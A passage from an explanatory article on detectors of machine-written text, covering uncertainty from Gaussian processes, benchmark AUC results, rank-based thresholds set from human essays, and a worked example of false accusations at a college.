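$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\mu=2$ and no variance, $p$ is 0.98. With the same $\mu$ and a variance of 15, it is $\Phi(0.5)$, or 0.69. The detector can then decline to judge the texts it is least sure about.

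The results use AUC computed only over false positive rates up to 1%, where 0.5 again means guessing. Every detector in the table was tested on RAID text whose generator and type of alteration, such as paraphrasing or misspelling, did not appear in the training examples.

| Detector | News | Reddit | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three views, 32 + 32 examples | 0.930 | 0.775 | 0.895 |
| RoBERTa, finetuned on the same examples | 0.925 | 0.711 | 0.861 |
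| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.741 | 0.649 | 0.791 |

All three views together scored 0.88 on RAID, compared with 0.77 for the best single view, so combining them helps. The lead over RoBERTa on news is far smaller than the variation between runs. Both the generator and the alteration were new, so the test doesn't measure how well the detector handles a new generator alone. On another benchmark, which used human texts continued by a machine, Fast-DetectGPT did better, at 0.68 against 0.61.

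The design mostly doesn't handle a change of text type, since the user has to supply labelled examples of the new type. In one test without such examples, the Gaussian processes scored 0.73, while a plain logistic regression on all the features together scored 0.77. The variance did rise sharply, as it should, when a classifier built on English news was applied to Arabic news. The probabilities are less trustworthy than the paper suggests. On RAID they differed from the actual frequencies by about 23 percentage points on average, compared with about 10 for Fast-DetectGPT's scores after a standard calibration.

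### Setting the threshold from human text

Human text is much easier to collect than text from an unknown generator, and it is enough to fix the false positive rate. The user scores $n$ human texts of the kind the detector will judge, and flags a new text only if its score is higher than the $k$-th highest of them. If the next human text is a random draw from the same source, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n+1$, so

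$$P(\text{false alarm})=\frac{k}{n+1}$$

If a college has 999 essays from before chatbots existed and uses their tenth-highest detector score as its threshold, the false positive rate is 10/1,000, or 1%, whatever generator the students use.

That 1% is an average over possible samples of essays. With 999 essays, the true rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 99 essays and the highest score as the threshold, the average is also 1%, but the true rate has a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding 3%. With 32 human texts, no threshold can guarantee an average rate below 1/33, or about 3%.

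We still don't know what share of machine-written texts the detector catches. Suppose 900 of the college's next 1,000 essays are written by people and 100 by machines. Suppose also that the college uses plain log-likelihood, with the catch rates Wu and colleagues measured at a 1% false positive rate.

| | If ChatGLM wrote the 100 | If Claude wrote the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human essays flagged | 9 | 9 |
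| Machine essays flagged | 93 | 12 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 91% | 57% |

Nine students face a false accusation either way, but with Claude they make up almost half of those accused. The college could not tell from the 999 old essays which column applies.

The catch rate can change even when the generators stay the same. Song and colleagues compared the plain and human-like machine texts with the same human texts, so the threshold was the same for both. At a 5% false positive rate, the published accuracies imply that Binoculars caught about 71% of the plain texts and 55% of the human-like ones.

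The guarantee also covers only human writing like the sample. If the threshold was set on university essays, the rate at which the detector would wrongly flag schoolchildren or journalists is unknown, so each new kind of text needs its own human sample.

The number of flags does put a lower limit on the amount of machine text in a pool. If a share $f$ of the pool gets flagged, the share of machine texts $\pi$ must satisfy, apart from chance variation,

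$$\pi\ge\frac{f-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{FPR}}$$

because the detector can't catch more than all of them. In the example, the true share is 10%. The 102 flags in the ChatGLM case imply at least 9.3%, while the 21 flags in the Claude case imply only 1.1%.
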